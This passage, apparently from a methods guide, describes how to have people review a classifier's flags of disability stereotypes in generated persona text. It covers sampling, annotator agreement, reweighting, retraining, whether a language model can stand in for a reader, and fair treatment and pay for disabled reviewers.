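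### A review procedure

For the 10,000 sentences in the example, a review could work like this:

1. Mix the 2,120 flagged sentences with 1,000 random unflagged ones and hide which are which. Show each sentence with its whole persona.
2. Have two people read each item independently and answer "stereotype", "no stereotype" or "can't tell". For sentences about a disability, at least one of them should have that disability.
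3. Send every item on which they differ to three more readers. Do the same with a random tenth of the items on which they agree, because two readers will often agree by chance on a sentence that divides people in general.
4. Store each person's first answer, the reason for any doubt and, with consent, the reviewer's relevant background. Only then reveal the detector's label and any explanation. If reviewers change their minds, store the second answer separately.
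5. Leave an item marked as disputed if five readers can't agree, and record the count. A discussion can help to improve the instructions, but it shouldn't overwrite the original answers.

If the first two readers differ on 15% of items, this takes about 8,400 readings, or 47 hours at 20 seconds each. Applying the same procedure to all 10,000 sentences would take about 150 hours. Careful review therefore takes much less time with a detector than without one, but not much less than the 56 hours one person would need to read every sentence once.

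Before training on any of the answers, the developers should set aside some whole personas for testing. They can then add the first answers from the remaining personas to the training data, for both flagged and unflagged sentences. If three of five readers flagged a sentence, its target score can be 0.6 instead of 1, so that the classifier learns to be less certain about it. If reviewers keep rejecting flags on sentences about support workers, the developers should write more harmless sentences about them, because a few individual corrections may not remove the shortcut.

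The reviewed sentences aren't a fair sample of the tool's output, because the review includes every flagged sentence but only about an eighth of the unflagged ones. About 13% of the reviewed sentences would be stereotypes, compared with 5% of all 10,000. Estimating the overall rate requires counting each reviewed unflagged sentence 7.88 times. With 410 stereotypes among the flagged sentences and 11 in the unflagged sample, this gives about 497 stereotypes, close to the true 500.

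The team should decide in advance how many misses it can accept. If 300 random unflagged sentences contain no stereotypes, there could still be about 100 among all 7,880. To be reasonably sure there are fewer than 20, reviewers would need to read about 1,500 sentences without finding one. Retraining can stop when scores on the reserved personas no longer improve by more than the margin of error. If most flags for a label are still wrong after two or three rounds, it would be better to switch that label off than to keep asking people to correct it.

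A team may also want to replace one of the readers with a language model. *AltRA-Test* (2026) describes a test of whether a model is good enough to do this when each person has labelled only a few items. In its simulations, models that were worse than the human annotators passed less than 5% of the time. Panels of three people made the best use of the annotations, but tasks with only two labels or few answers per item needed more items. Even a model that passes shouldn't replace the disabled reader in the second step, because it could agree with reviewers on most sentences and still miss the ones that only a few of them would catch.

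### The burden on disabled reviewers

False flags take up reviewers' time, and for disability stereotypes much of that time has to come from disabled people. Smith and colleagues warn that even when this work is paid, disabled people can end up doing an unfair share of correcting others' language. They think a first pass by AI could reduce the load, but this depends on its accuracy. In the example, raising the specificity from 82% to 95% would cut false flags from 1,710 to 475, which would help reviewers more than any improvement to the explanations.

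Before disabled reviewers see the flags, other staff can remove some obvious errors, such as a flag on a sentence that isn't about any person or group. They shouldn't remove flags on praise or descriptions of help, because outsiders are most likely to overlook the problems in those sentences. Disabled reviewers should also see a random sample of the flags that staff removed.

The material can be distressing even when it is politely worded. One caregiver in the Persona-L interviews recalled doctors asking whether the family really wanted to treat a relative's cancer, since life would be easier if they didn't. Reviewers should be able to skip any item without giving a reason, and sessions should be short. Smith and colleagues paid their first group $4.50 for a survey that took 18 minutes on average, or $15 an hour. They paid up to $4 more to people who needed longer, many of whom used assistive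 technology. Paying by the hour avoids penalising slower readers without the need for such top-ups.

Reviewers with Down syndrome may need plain-language instructions, audio or a supporter in the room. The supporter can read a persona aloud and explain a word, but the recorded answer has to be the reviewer's own. Reviewers may also find it easier to answer a question about a whole persona, such as "Does Anna sound like a real person to you?", than to judge every sentence.
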